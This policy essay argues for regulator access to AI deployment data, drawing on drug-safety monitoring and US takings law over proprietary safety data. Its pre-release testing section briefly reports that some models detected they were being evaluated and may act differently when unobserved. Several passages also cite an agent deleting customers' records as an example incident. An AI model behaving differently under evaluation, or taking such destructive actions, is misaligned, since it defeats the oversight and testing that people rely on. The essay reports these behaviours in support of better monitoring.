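# Access to AI deployment data for oversight: lessons from drug safety monitoring

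## Drug safety monitoring, AI deployment data and the problem of access

Pharmacovigilance means detecting, assessing and preventing harms from medicines, especially after the medicines enter general use. Doctors, patients, manufacturers and regulators take part, and most rich countries require manufacturers by law to report the harms they learn of. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have no monitoring system as old or as extensive. The companies that run them hold most of the records of how people use them and what goes wrong. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes that information as inaccessible to policymakers and the public.

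People who write about AI oversight often use drug safety monitoring as a model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems while they run, lists it as a natural analogue, along with financial transaction monitoring and aviation safety reporting. The paper treats drug monitoring as the right model specifically for tracking the capabilities of deployed systems, because the thing regulated is "the deployed system as actually used" and not the system as approved at release. It adds that a regulator can run the reporting channel itself, which helps when the company has reasons to withhold information. How closely the two fields resemble each other is open to dispute, but drug regulators have argued with companies over safety data for about sixty years, and the outcomes are on record.

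### Why harms appear after approval

A medicine reaches the market after clinical trials. According to WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification*, these trials study a relatively small number of selected people for a short time, so some side effects emerge only later. The rule of three, a simple calculation, shows how much a small trial can miss.

Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none of them suffers a particular event. If the drug causes that event with probability p in each patient, the chance that all n patients escape it is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the largest p compatible with this result is the one that makes that chance 5 per cent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the general solution, which here is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 3,000 patients that comes to 1 in 1,002. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer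 is close to 3/n once n passes about 30. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* offers 3/n as a check on claims in trial reports that a drug is safe because nobody saw a serious event. The trials in this example show only that the true rate is probably no worse than about 1 in 1,000.

That can be very weak reassurance. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, give the example of 6,000 patients who each take a drug for six months, 3,000 person-years in all, with no liver failures. The upper limit on the rate is 1 case per 1,000 person-years. If the background rate, the rate that would occur without the drug, is 1 per 100,000 person-years, the trials can rule out only a hundredfold or greater increase. If the drug multiplied liver failure by fifty, the chance of no cases in the trials would still be more than one in five.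 If a million people then took it for a year, about 500 of them would suffer liver failure, compared with 10 without the drug.

The rule also makes a trial look more informative than it is, because it assumes that later users resemble the trial patients and that somebody would have noticed the event. Hammad and colleagues warn that entry criteria can shape which harms show up, and that follow-up may end before slow harms appear.

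Tests of an AI model before release suffer more from this second weakness than from small numbers. A developer can run a million automated test prompts far more cheaply than a drug company can enrol a million patients, but those prompts may not resemble real use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) observe in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, that most such tests take place in controlled settings and that a model may respond differently to the same input on two occasions. They also note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently elsewhere. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that users also connect models to other tools, which extends the models' abilities in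 unpredictable ways. Three thousand test sessions without a failure still give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, but the bound holds only for sessions like the tests.

### Events, signals and denominators

An adverse event is a harm that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. For example, a heart attack a week after a patient starts a new tablet is an adverse event, even though the patient might have had it anyway. The definition is deliberately broad because a reporting system that required proof of cause would collect very little. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A signal is evidence that a product may cause a harm, strong enough to justify investigation but usually well short of proof. Committees have revised these terms over the decades and dropped others, and the glossary of the Council for International Organizations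 of Medical Sciences (CIOMS, 2021) lists the old definitions beside the new.

Reports alone give only a count. To calculate a rate, an investigator also needs the exposure denominator, which is the total amount of use, measured in patient-years for a drug and perhaps in sessions for an AI agent. Forty reports of seizures would be alarming for a drug with 2,000 users but unremarkable for one with 20 million. In practice, the denominator for a drug is often estimated from sales or prescriptions, while the numerator is distorted because harms are under-reported and reports increase when the press or lawyers take an interest. Hammad and colleagues therefore treat a reporting rate as a rough proxy for the true rate.

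In 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride exposed the harm done by thalidomide, a sedative, in a letter to *The Lancet* about women who had taken it during pregnancy. The letter compared rates of malformation, which *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018) gives as about 1.5 per cent of babies ordinarily and up to 20 per cent after thalidomide. One doctor can see an effect of that size. If a drug harmed 1 in 1,000, a doctor with 200 exposed patients would most likely see no cases, and only pooled records would reveal the harm.

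The main dates in the growth of such pooling, and of the law behind it, are these:

- 1961: McBride in Australia and Widukind Lenz in Germany link thalidomide to birth defects.
- 1962: The US Congress requires companies to supply evidence that a drug works, as well as evidence of safety, before they sell it.
- 1964: Britain introduces the Yellow Card, a form for reporting suspected drug reactions.
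- 1968: The World Health Organization starts its international drug monitoring programme with ten member countries.
- 1993: The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launches MedWatch, its reporting programme for health professionals and the public.
- 2007: Congress passes the FDA Amendments Act, which widens the agency's powers over drugs already on sale.
- 2010: The European Union adopts new pharmacovigilance legislation, which took effect in 2012 according to Khan, Hamid and Babar (2023), in *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries*.

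### Deployment telemetry and who holds it

Deployment telemetry is the nearest AI counterpart to prescription records and case reports. It consists of the logs, usage counts, monitoring flags and incident files that a developer or deployer collects about a model in use. Stein and colleagues sort post-deployment information into three classes, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division. In the table, "host" means whoever runs the model on servers and supplies its output to others.

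| Class | What it covers | Example | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model integration and usage data | Which applications, industries and regions use a model, and how much | Volume of model use by industry code | The model's host |
| Application-level usage data | What people do with a particular application | A log showing how often an assistant opens a web browser | The application's developer |
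| Impact and incident data | Harms, near misses and wider social effects | Number of accounts closed for misuse | Divided between companies and the people and institutions that see the harm |

The arrangements in the last column vary considerably. OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT, so it holds both of the first two classes. When Duolingo builds a language tutor on OpenAI's GPT-4, Duolingo receives the users' data and the host also processes it, though customers often expect the host not to look at it. Mistral developed Mistral Large, but Microsoft has hosted it on Microsoft's cloud. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, anyone with suitable hardware can host it. Stein and colleagues concede that collecting usage data at scale would then be difficult. A right of access that named only developers would therefore cover a large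 share of the records for some products but few for others.

Incident data are the most difficult class, because no single party has a full record of an incident. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), Anthropic publishes counts of accounts banned for breaking its usage policy, appeals processed and requests from law enforcement, along with reports on particular cases of misuse. The number of bans measures enforcement, so it can rise because misuse rose or because detection improved. Stein and colleagues note that an obligation to report such figures might tempt a company to detect less. The harm usually happens outside the company. A hospital may know that a patient took a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice, but only the company has the conversation and knows how many other people asked the same question. Ziosi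 and colleagues list linking usage data to real-world impacts as one of the field's unsolved problems.

### Three ways in which data become proprietary

Companies and their critics both call such records proprietary, and the word covers three rather different situations.

The law can protect data as a trade secret if it has commercial value because outsiders do not know it. Some telemetry plausibly qualifies. Figures on use by industry or region, for example, could reveal gaps in the market to competitors. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity but still recommend that governments ask for the figures. A file on an agent that deleted a customer's records seems harder to justify as a trade secret, although a competitor might still learn something from it about the developer's safeguards.

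Contracts and engineering can put data out of reach even when no trade secret is involved. A developer may promise a business customer to delete prompts once the model has answered them, encrypt them so that only the customer can read them, or leave the logs on the customer's own machines. Rao and colleagues repeat a warning that privacy commitments to enterprise customers may block sharing, and that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. An authority with strong enough powers can order a company to reveal a trade secret, but it cannot obtain a log that nobody kept. For such records, a right of access is worth little without a duty to retain them, and that duty would conflict with privacy terms that customers have good reasons to want.

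According to Stein and colleagues, model companies keep usage information private by default, and voluntary disclosure has done little to change this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they make public and found usage and impact after release among the most opaque subjects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may be because the index changed its indicators and added companies that year, but Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to publish. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that reviewed 13 organisations, reports, however, that the public has more information on AI usage than ever, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

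A company's habit of withholding data has no legal force, so a clear legal demand may be enough to end it. But years of withholding can help the company claim the data as a trade secret, because it generally has to show that it kept the information secret.

### Regulator access and public disclosure

Much of the resistance to sharing data is resistance to public disclosure, but an access rule could instead require regulator access, which gives an authority the right to see data without making them public. A trade secret can stay secret after inspection by an official bound to confidentiality, but not after publication. Details of how people misuse a model may help investigators, but publishing them may also help attackers. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, expect companies to share some sensitive information only with specific regulators. They cite a working arrangement from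 another industry, in which card companies send anonymised payment data to Britain's Office for National Statistics, which makes the data available for economic research. Europe's drug-reaction database is similarly layered, with companies sending reports to it directly and the public consulting it through a separate portal, as Khan and colleagues describe.

Stein and colleagues caution that where governments have promised companies full confidentiality for monitoring after sale, commercial interests and public safety can conflict, and outsiders then cannot check how the regulator resolved the conflict. The transparency index scores what companies publish, so a low score does not show how much regulators can see.

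An overseer, meaning a body outside the company with a duty to check safety, could therefore have a right to see records that never become public. To be useful, the right would have to apply to whichever party holds the data, cover denominators such as total use as well as incident files, and require companies to keep logs they would otherwise delete. Lawmakers could create the right before a serious harm occurs, or wait to learn from one which records they lacked. By then, companies may have come to regard the data as theirs. When should lawmakers create this right, and what should it contain?

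## When safety data become protected property

In the United States, whether the government must pay a company to publish its safety data can depend on when the company submitted them. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984) that a trade secret can be property in this sense. The case concerned pesticides, but the data were studies of a product's effects on people and the environment, which the regulator required before allowing sales, much as drug regulators do. The Court has not heard another case about an alleged taking of a trade secret since then (Musser, 2026, *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*), although it still cites *Monsanto* favourably. European courts have dealt with similar disputes over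 drug data mainly under laws on access to official documents.

### Monsanto and the three periods

Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data that it gave federal regulators to register its pesticides. It objected to letting the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) release the data to the public. It also objected to letting the agency rely on them when a competitor applied to register a similar pesticide, which would spare the competitor the cost of repeating the studies.

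Congress passed the federal pesticide law in 1947 and revised it heavily in 1972 and 1978. The 1947 law protected product formulas but contained no rule on safety data. In practice, the Department of Agriculture, which then ran the scheme, did not release those data. The 1972 version let companies mark parts of a submission as trade secrets. The EPA could not publish anything that qualified, and could use it for a competitor's application only if the company that submitted it agreed.

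Congress had not defined "trade secrets", and the EPA and the companies went to court over the term. The agency thought it covered little beyond formulas and manufacturing processes. Several courts agreed with the companies that the term covered any data that met the usual legal test, including safety studies. The EPA then could not publish much of the evidence it had used to approve pesticides. In 1978 Congress responded by opening health, safety and environmental data to public disclosure. It kept some protection for manufacturing processes and for details of inert ingredients, and barred the EPA from giving the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the submitter's consent.

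The Court judged Monsanto's data by the rules in force when the company submitted them:

| Date of submission | Rule on safety data at the time | Could Monsanto reasonably expect secrecy? | Is disclosure a taking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | None | No, because Congress had promised nothing | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA must not publish designated trade secrets | Yes, because Congress had guaranteed it | It can be |
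| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA may publish most safety data | No, because Congress had announced disclosure | No |

Even for the middle period, Monsanto had to show that the data were trade secrets under Missouri law, that it had marked them as such when it submitted them, and that the EPA's action broke the assurance then in force. If the EPA had used the data for a competitor, Monsanto also had to go through arbitration first, because the competitor's payment might cover the whole loss.

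The U.S. Supreme Court applied the dates strictly. In 1975 Congress had extended the 1972 protections back to data submitted since January 1970, but the Court gave Monsanto no benefit from this. It considered what a company expected when it submitted its data, and a promise Congress made later could not have affected that.

The remedy also limited Monsanto's victory. The Supreme Court set aside a lower court's order forbidding the EPA to apply the 1978 rules. Because companies could sue the federal government for compensation under the Tucker Act, the EPA remained free to publish even the data it had promised to protect, though the government would have to pay for them.

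### What makes an expectation reasonable

The Court decided the case by asking whether the government had interfered with a "reasonable investment-backed expectation". This is one of three factors listed in *Penn Central* (1978), a dispute over building above a New York railway station. The other two are the economic impact of a regulation and the character of the government's action. For Monsanto's data, the Court found expectations so important that it hardly needed the other factors. To have such an expectation, a company must have invested money and had a legal basis for relying on secrecy, rather than just hoping for it.

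After 1978 Monsanto had no such grounds, because it knew the terms when it submitted data in return for the right to sell. The Court remarked that a company that valued secrecy more than the American market could choose to sell its pesticide only abroad.

The majority needed a different argument for data submitted before 1972, because Monsanto had not been told then that its data would be disclosed. The Trade Secrets Act, a general criminal statute, already punished federal employees who revealed companies' secrets without legal authority. The majority replied that the Act did not guarantee confidentiality, because a later law could authorise disclosure. It added that pesticides had long attracted public concern and regulation, so companies should have seen a substantial chance that the government would one day favour disclosure.

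Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented on this point alone, against the seven other justices who took part. She thought publishing data from before 1972 would be a taking. Until 1970 the regulators' policy was to keep such data confidential, and in her view the threat of prosecution gave companies at least as much reason for confidence as the 1972 promise, which carried almost no penalty. She found it odd that a company with good lawyers could rely on a promise of secrecy only if Congress had put it in the pesticide statute itself. She also asked why heavy regulation would defeat any earlier expectation of secrecy but not the one that arose in 1972, when regulation was becoming heavier.

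The majority never really answered that question, but legislators can still use its result. In this case, an explicit promise of secrecy bound the government, at least to the extent of having to pay, while silence did not. Musser concludes that where a company must submit data to obtain a licence, lawmakers can keep open the possibility of publishing the data later by not promising secrecy. Scholars disagree about how far that protects a statute. Some think the absence of a promise defeats any claim, while others think that making a company give up property in exchange for a licence is itself unconstitutional.

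### Tobacco, raisins and drug prices

Later cases give companies more legal support. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to disclose their products' ingredients, and in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) the federal appeals court in Boston struck the law down. According to Musser, no other court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority disagreed about the reason. One thought that publication destroys a trade secret completely and is therefore a per se taking, meaning one that courts find without weighing other factors. The other would have limited that rule to land, but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test.

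The Massachusetts law, like the 1978 pesticide amendments, gave companies notice of disclosure, but a court still struck it down. The companies had developed their formulas before the law existed, and not to obtain a permit. The law also provided no way to claim compensation, which Musser treats as the main practical difference from the pesticide scheme. Musser recommends that legislators create an arbitration procedure so that a court has less reason to strike down the whole statute.

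In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court limited the argument that companies accept conditions by choosing to sell. A federal programme required raisin growers in some years to set aside part of their crop for the government, to support prices. The government cited the Monsanto case and argued that growers who wanted to sell raisins had agreed to the terms. The Court disagreed, holding that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can withhold until the seller gives up property. It contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides, which need a licence. *Horne* was about physical goods, so it does not decide what a government may do with information, but it weakens any access rule whose only defence is that AI developers can stay out of the market. A licensing law for especially dangerous models would be closer to the pesticide scheme than a condition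 on selling ordinary chatbots would be.

In a dispute over drug prices, by contrast, the state has prevailed so far. In 2018 Oregon required drug manufacturers to report costs, revenues and prices to a state agency, which may publish trade secrets only if disclosure is in the public interest. The trade association PhRMA challenged the law and won in the trial court, even though Oregon had never disclosed a trade secret, according to the property-law blog inversecondemnation. The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025).

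According to the ruling's opponents, the appeals court reasoned that companies in a "highly regulated" industry cannot reasonably expect to keep such secrets. PhRMA (2026) has asked the Supreme Court whether that can be true of every company in such an industry. *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the justices had asked the federal government whether they should take the case. If they take it and reject the reasoning, a government that has merely stayed silent will be in a weaker position than it was in 1984, and having given clear notice will matter more.

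### Bulk demands for user records

Even if an authority publishes none of the data it collects, its demand for them may violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. To find illegal short-term lets, New York City passed an ordinance in 2018 that required home-rental platforms to hand over monthly records on almost all their listings in the city, including hosts' names and addresses. In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), a federal judge in Manhattan blocked the ordinance before it took effect. The judge accepted that a platform has a protected interest in its user records, and thought the city was unlikely to justify collecting nearly all of them every month without suspicion about particular hosts.

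This was one trial judge's preliminary ruling, and in 2020 the city settled with Airbnb and adopted a narrower reporting law. The problem the judge identified is still relevant to deployment telemetry. A demand for every conversation on a chatbot would closely resemble the New York ordinance, but a demand for the file on a particular incident, or for total sessions by industry, would not.

The procedure for demanding data matters as well as the amount demanded. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a case about police inspection of hotel guest registers, the Supreme Court held that a business must generally have a chance to contest a demand for its records before a neutral decision-maker. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but the Court had applied it to only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. An AI access law would therefore be safer from legal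 challenge if it gave companies a way to object. Unlike a takings claim, a Fourth Amendment claim does not depend much on whether anyone promised secrecy, so early notice would help the authority less.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

On 29 December 2025 xAI, the maker of the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over AB 2013. This law requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It lists twelve topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the data contain personal information. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 1 January 2022. It has no exception for trade secrets, and according to LawAI, a legal research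 institute, it does not specify how detailed the summary must be.

xAI makes two takings arguments in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The first is that publication is a per se taking, because a trade secret consists of the power to exclude others from information, and a law that forces the owner to publish the information leaves nothing of that power. One of the *Reilly* judges took much the same view, but Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no one who has won a trade-secret case on this argument and doubts that xAI will. California can also answer that it is setting a condition for doing business in the state and appropriates nothing for itself.

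The second part applies the *Penn Central* factors. The company argues that disclosure would let rivals copy its data mix, that consumers could do little with the information, and that it had invested in reliance on existing law. It began developing its datasets in early 2023, before the bill appeared in January 2024.

PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law for xAI while the case continued. The judge accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had written about the AI industry in general terms without alleging that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Its free-speech claim came closer, and the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would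 succeed.

xAI had not identified a secret that the law would expose, so the court did not have to decide what the company could reasonably expect. The ruling is therefore weak evidence on that question, which decided the pesticide case. But it does show that a developer has to describe its secrets fairly precisely before it can benefit from an argument about expectations. xAI made this harder for itself by posting a limited summary on 30 December 2025 that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published summaries, and Hattingh thinks it would be highly unusual for information at that level of detail to be a trade secret.

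The weakest part of California's position is probably the law's reach back to 2022. A developer that dislikes a new condition can keep its next model off the Californian market, but it cannot undo a release from two years ago. Hattingh concedes that the argument about voluntary conditions is considerably weaker for models already released. For xAI, the contested period is shorter than the statute's, because the company did not exist until 2023. The data choices most likely to qualify for protection are those it made between early 2023 and January 2024, or perhaps September 2024, when the governor signed the bill, because it had notice when it developed anything later.

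The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that California's lawyers argued in their brief that xAI had not named a specific secret it would have to publish. The company argued in its written reply that rivals could learn which data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in force. Because the appeal concerns only temporary relief, a ruling may leave the takings question open for some time.

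### The argument for acting early

Hattingh argues that now is a good time to make rules about AI companies' secrets, because expectations are not yet settled. The rules will be harder to change once developers rely on secrecy in their commercial strategies. There is no tradition of protecting summaries of training data, since nobody produced them until recently. AI regulation had barely begun when xAI made its investments, and in Hattingh's view the company could not reasonably assume that none would follow. California already requires disclosures about goods including cleaning products, cookware and pesticides.

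The pesticide case supports this up to a point. Congress gave clear notice in 1978, and companies that submitted data afterwards had no claim. The case also shows how a careless promise can restrict the government, which could have published the data from 1972 to 1978 freely if Congress had not guaranteed their secrecy. Some AI laws already contain similar language. Hattingh notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act exempt trade secrets from the safety disclosures they require.

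Developers have a good argument that the expectation already exists. Federal and California law protect trade secrets in every industry, so no industry needs a promise of its own. Justice O'Connor reasoned similarly in 1984, and xAI also cites a more recent Supreme Court statement that a government may not extinguish a property interest "that it recognizes everywhere else" to avoid paying for it.

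The majority opinion in the pesticide case also helps developers more than it first appears to. The law's silence counted against Monsanto because pesticides had long been regulated, under federal statute since 1910. A company founded in 2023 can say that its industry had no such history. Hattingh concludes from the same fact that a developer could not count on staying unregulated. The U.S. Supreme Court has not said which inference is right for a young industry. In *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Oregon case, xAI also challenges the Court's reasoning for highly regulated businesses, arguing that they should not lose their secrets merely because they chose to operate.

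This reply is strongest for secrets that existed before the law that would make them public, and much weaker for information a developer has yet to create. Even if every existing AI trade secret deserves full protection, a legislature that waits five years will face five more years of secrets and of investment that relied on them. Early notice therefore has some value on either view of the law. But it cannot guarantee much, because *Reilly* and *Horne* both suggest that some conditions are invalid however early a government announces them.

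### Usage logs and disclosure to a regulator

AB 2013 requires a short public description of the data used to train a model. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit supporting California in the appeal, compares it to an ingredient label and stresses that developers need not disclose datasets, algorithms or source code. Deployment telemetry is more detailed and accumulates every day, and much of it comes from customers. A developer could describe a trade secret in its logs far more precisely than xAI has so far described one in its datasets.

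Publishing full logs could do real commercial damage to developers. Musser explains that a third party with access to a model's inputs and outputs can use them to train a smaller model that imitates it at much lower cost, a technique called distillation. A large collection of conversations would supply those inputs and outputs. If a law required developers to publish their logs, a takings claim might well succeed.

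Giving a regulator access threatens a trade secret much less than publication does, because the secret survives inspection by officials bound to confidentiality. In 1984, O'Connor drew a related distinction between publication and use inside the EPA, noting that internal use did not affect Monsanto's position in foreign markets. Hattingh suggests that controlled disclosure to regulators could serve some of the public interest behind AB 2013.

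In Monsanto's pesticide case, even the EPA's internal use of data could be a taking, so keeping data confidential does not always prevent one. The harm in that case came from helping a competitor obtain a registration. An overseer that reads a developer's incident files to find out why an agent deleted customers' records gives no rival an advantage. But if the overseer used one developer's expensive safety tests to approve another developer's model, it would be doing what Monsanto complained of.

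The U.S. Supreme Court stated in a footnote that if published data reveal a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the owner cannot claim that decline as the taking of a trade secret, because the product has become less valuable to customers and the company has lost no edge over its competitors. A developer might fear that publishing an incident report would drive customers away, but on this reasoning it would have no claim for that loss.

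Much of the retroactivity problem also doesn't arise with usage logs, because most of the logs an overseer will want to see next year do not exist yet. A law that applied from a stated future date would cover only records that companies made after they knew the terms. A demand for logs they already hold, however, would raise the same objection as California's reach back to 2022.

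## How drug-safety mandates grew and what late access cost

American law extended drug companies' safety duties in 1962, 1985 and 2007, each time after trouble with a particular drug. The three cases only partly fit a pattern in which regulators lacked information, people died, and lawmakers then granted access to it, because the FDA sometimes already had the information or a right to obtain it.

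| Rule | Failure that preceded it | Gap it exposed | What the rule added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 amendments | Thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States | Companies had no general duty to report on a drug after approval | Records, reports and inspections as a condition of keeping approval |
| 1985 regulation | The FDA approved Oraflex without knowing of deaths in Britain | Foreign cases reached the FDA late or not at all | Prompt reports of serious, unexpected reactions from any country |
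| 2007 Amendments Act | Vioxx stayed on sale for four years after a trial suggested a heart risk | The FDA could not order safety studies, and many trial results stayed private | Required studies, fines, public trial results and a surveillance system |

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

In 1937, a US company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent, and 107 people died. As Fornasier and colleagues recount, Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies show a drug was safe before they sold it. Selling thalidomide in the United States therefore required the FDA's permission. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, doubted the drug was safe and withheld approval, so the country largely escaped the birth defects it caused in Europe.

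The scare still helped get the 1962 drug amendments through Congress. The amendments required proof that drugs work. They also required companies to keep records of clinical experience with their approved drugs and to report on it as the FDA specified. FDA officials could inspect and copy the records. If a company repeatedly or deliberately failed to report, or refused an inspection, the agency could withdraw the drug's approval.

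Thalidomide explains why Congress passed the law, but it explains this reporting duty less well. The drug had not been approved in the United States, so no American company had hidden reports about it after approval. Congress was guarding against a failure that had happened in other countries, so this reform comes closest of the three to a mandate enacted in advance. Companies accepted the duty in return for permission to sell, much as pesticide makers later did.

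### Oraflex and the 1985 rule

Eli Lilly put benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug, on general sale in Britain in October 1980. The FDA approved it as Oraflex on 19 April 1982, after American trials with about 3,000 users. A British government register from February of that year already associated the drug with 27 deaths, but the FDA had no copy until a British official sent one on 27 May. Britain suspended the drug's licence on 4 August. By then its health officials had more than 3,500 reports of adverse effects, including 61 deaths. Later that day, Lilly announced that it would stop distributing the drug worldwide. These dates come from a 1983 report by the House Committee on Government Operations, which lawyers later attached to a filing in the Utah Supreme Court case *Ilo Marie Grundberg, Janice Gray v. The Upjohn Company* (1990).

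Lilly knew much more than the FDA did about adverse reactions to Oraflex, according to a Justice Department document summarised in the Pink Sheet's *Lilly Oraflex Adverse Reaction Reporting Was Limited to Cases Published*. By 23 June 1982 the company knew of about 50 unpublished liver and kidney reactions in Britain, but it had told the FDA only about cases published in medical journals. One article described five deaths. Lilly had heard of two of them in February and the other three on 7 April, twelve days before the drug was approved, but did not tell the FDA until 10 May, after the article was published. At least 26 Americans died of liver or kidney failure while Oraflex was on sale.

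The 1985 case against Lilly shows that the company already had some duty to report foreign cases. It pleaded guilty to 25 misdemeanours that August, and prosecutors said it had not made "required reports", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Eli Lilly Pleads Guilty of Failure to Disclose Oraflex-Linked Deaths* (1985). Lilly answered that the government had not charged it with any intentional violation, and its chairman maintained that nothing it had learned abroad before approval supported a different scientific conclusion. The judge fined the company $25,000.

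The FDA had also overlooked evidence in its own files. Companies could send reports of adverse reactions to either of two files, one for the experimental use of a drug and one for the application to sell it. The House committee found that the FDA did not routinely require its reviewers to read the experimental-use file. The reviewers missed several liver and kidney cases from the American trials, and the agency approved a label that wrongly said there had been no kidney disease in those trials. The FDA had not asked foreign regulators for their data either.

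In February 1985 the FDA issued new regulations that required companies to review safety information from any source, foreign or domestic, and to report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 working days. Companies also had to update the safety data while an application was pending. Oraflex probably influenced these provisions, but they were part of a broader revision meant to speed up drug approval, which the health department had announced before the House hearings of August 1982. For foreign cases, the new rule mostly clarified an existing duty and set a deadline, and it could do little about reports that the agency received but did not read.

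### Vioxx: the VIGOR trial

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. It belonged to a new class of drugs designed to relieve arthritis with less damage to the stomach than older painkillers. To test that advantage, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR, which randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or naproxen, an older drug. Merck gave the FDA the results in June 2000, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, a later study of the case.

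The stomach results were good, but the rofecoxib group had more heart attacks than the naproxen group. The trial article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that November gave these only as percentages, and presented the difference as a reduction in risk with naproxen. The percentages reflected 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, a risk ratio of 4.25. The article did not include three more heart attacks, all on rofecoxib. Adding them brings the counts to 20 and 4 and the ratio to 5.00, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the data) from 1.68 to 20.13.

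The journal's editors learned of the three heart attacks in 2001, when the FDA published updated figures, and assumed that they had occurred too late to be included in the article. A memorandum that lawyers later obtained by subpoena contradicted this. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) reported that at least two of the article's authors had known of the heart attacks four and a half months before publication.

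VIGOR had no placebo group, so its result could mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. Naproxen would have to prevent 80 per cent of heart attacks to account for a fivefold difference on its own. A pooled analysis of eleven observational studies in 2004 found a reduction of about 14 per cent. With that reduction, patients taking a harmless drug would have only about 1.2 times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen.

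Outsiders raised the alarm fairly early. Mukherjee (2001) reviewed published trials and companies' submissions to the FDA, and reported that patients on Vioxx in VIGOR had 2.38 times the risk of a wider group of events, including strokes and unstable angina. The drug's label carried a warning from April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after APPROVe, a trial of whether it prevented bowel polyps. The trial had 2,587 patients and did include a placebo group. Topol (2004), in *Failing the Public Health*, reported that 3.5 per cent of patients on Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9 per cent on placebo, and remarked that the discovery came "only by happenstance".

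### What Merck held

Merck was also running trials to test whether rofecoxib could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. On 8 April 2001 one of its statisticians combined the deaths from two of these trials and counted 34 among 1,069 patients on rofecoxib and 12 among 1,078 on placebo. The statistician estimated that the death rate was 2.99 times as high on rofecoxib as on placebo (95 per cent interval 1.55 to 5.77).

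The figures Merck gave the FDA three months later looked much less worrying, with 29 deaths on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, trace the discrepancy to the method of counting. The statistician had used intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every death in the group the patient was assigned to. The report to the FDA apparently left out most deaths that occurred more than 14 days after a patient stopped taking the tablets. This cutoff will miss some of the deaths caused by a drug that makes people ill enough to stop taking it before they die.

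In December 2001 the FDA noticed an excess of deaths on rofecoxib and asked Merck whether the ongoing trial's safety board knew. Merck replied that the trial had no such board, and that the company had not told the ethics committees at the trial sites because it saw no safety issue. It described the differences in deaths as small and most consistent with chance. The FDA received the intention-to-treat figures in 2003, without detailed analysis. Meanwhile the trial had continued for about two years, during which another 20 patients on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo died.

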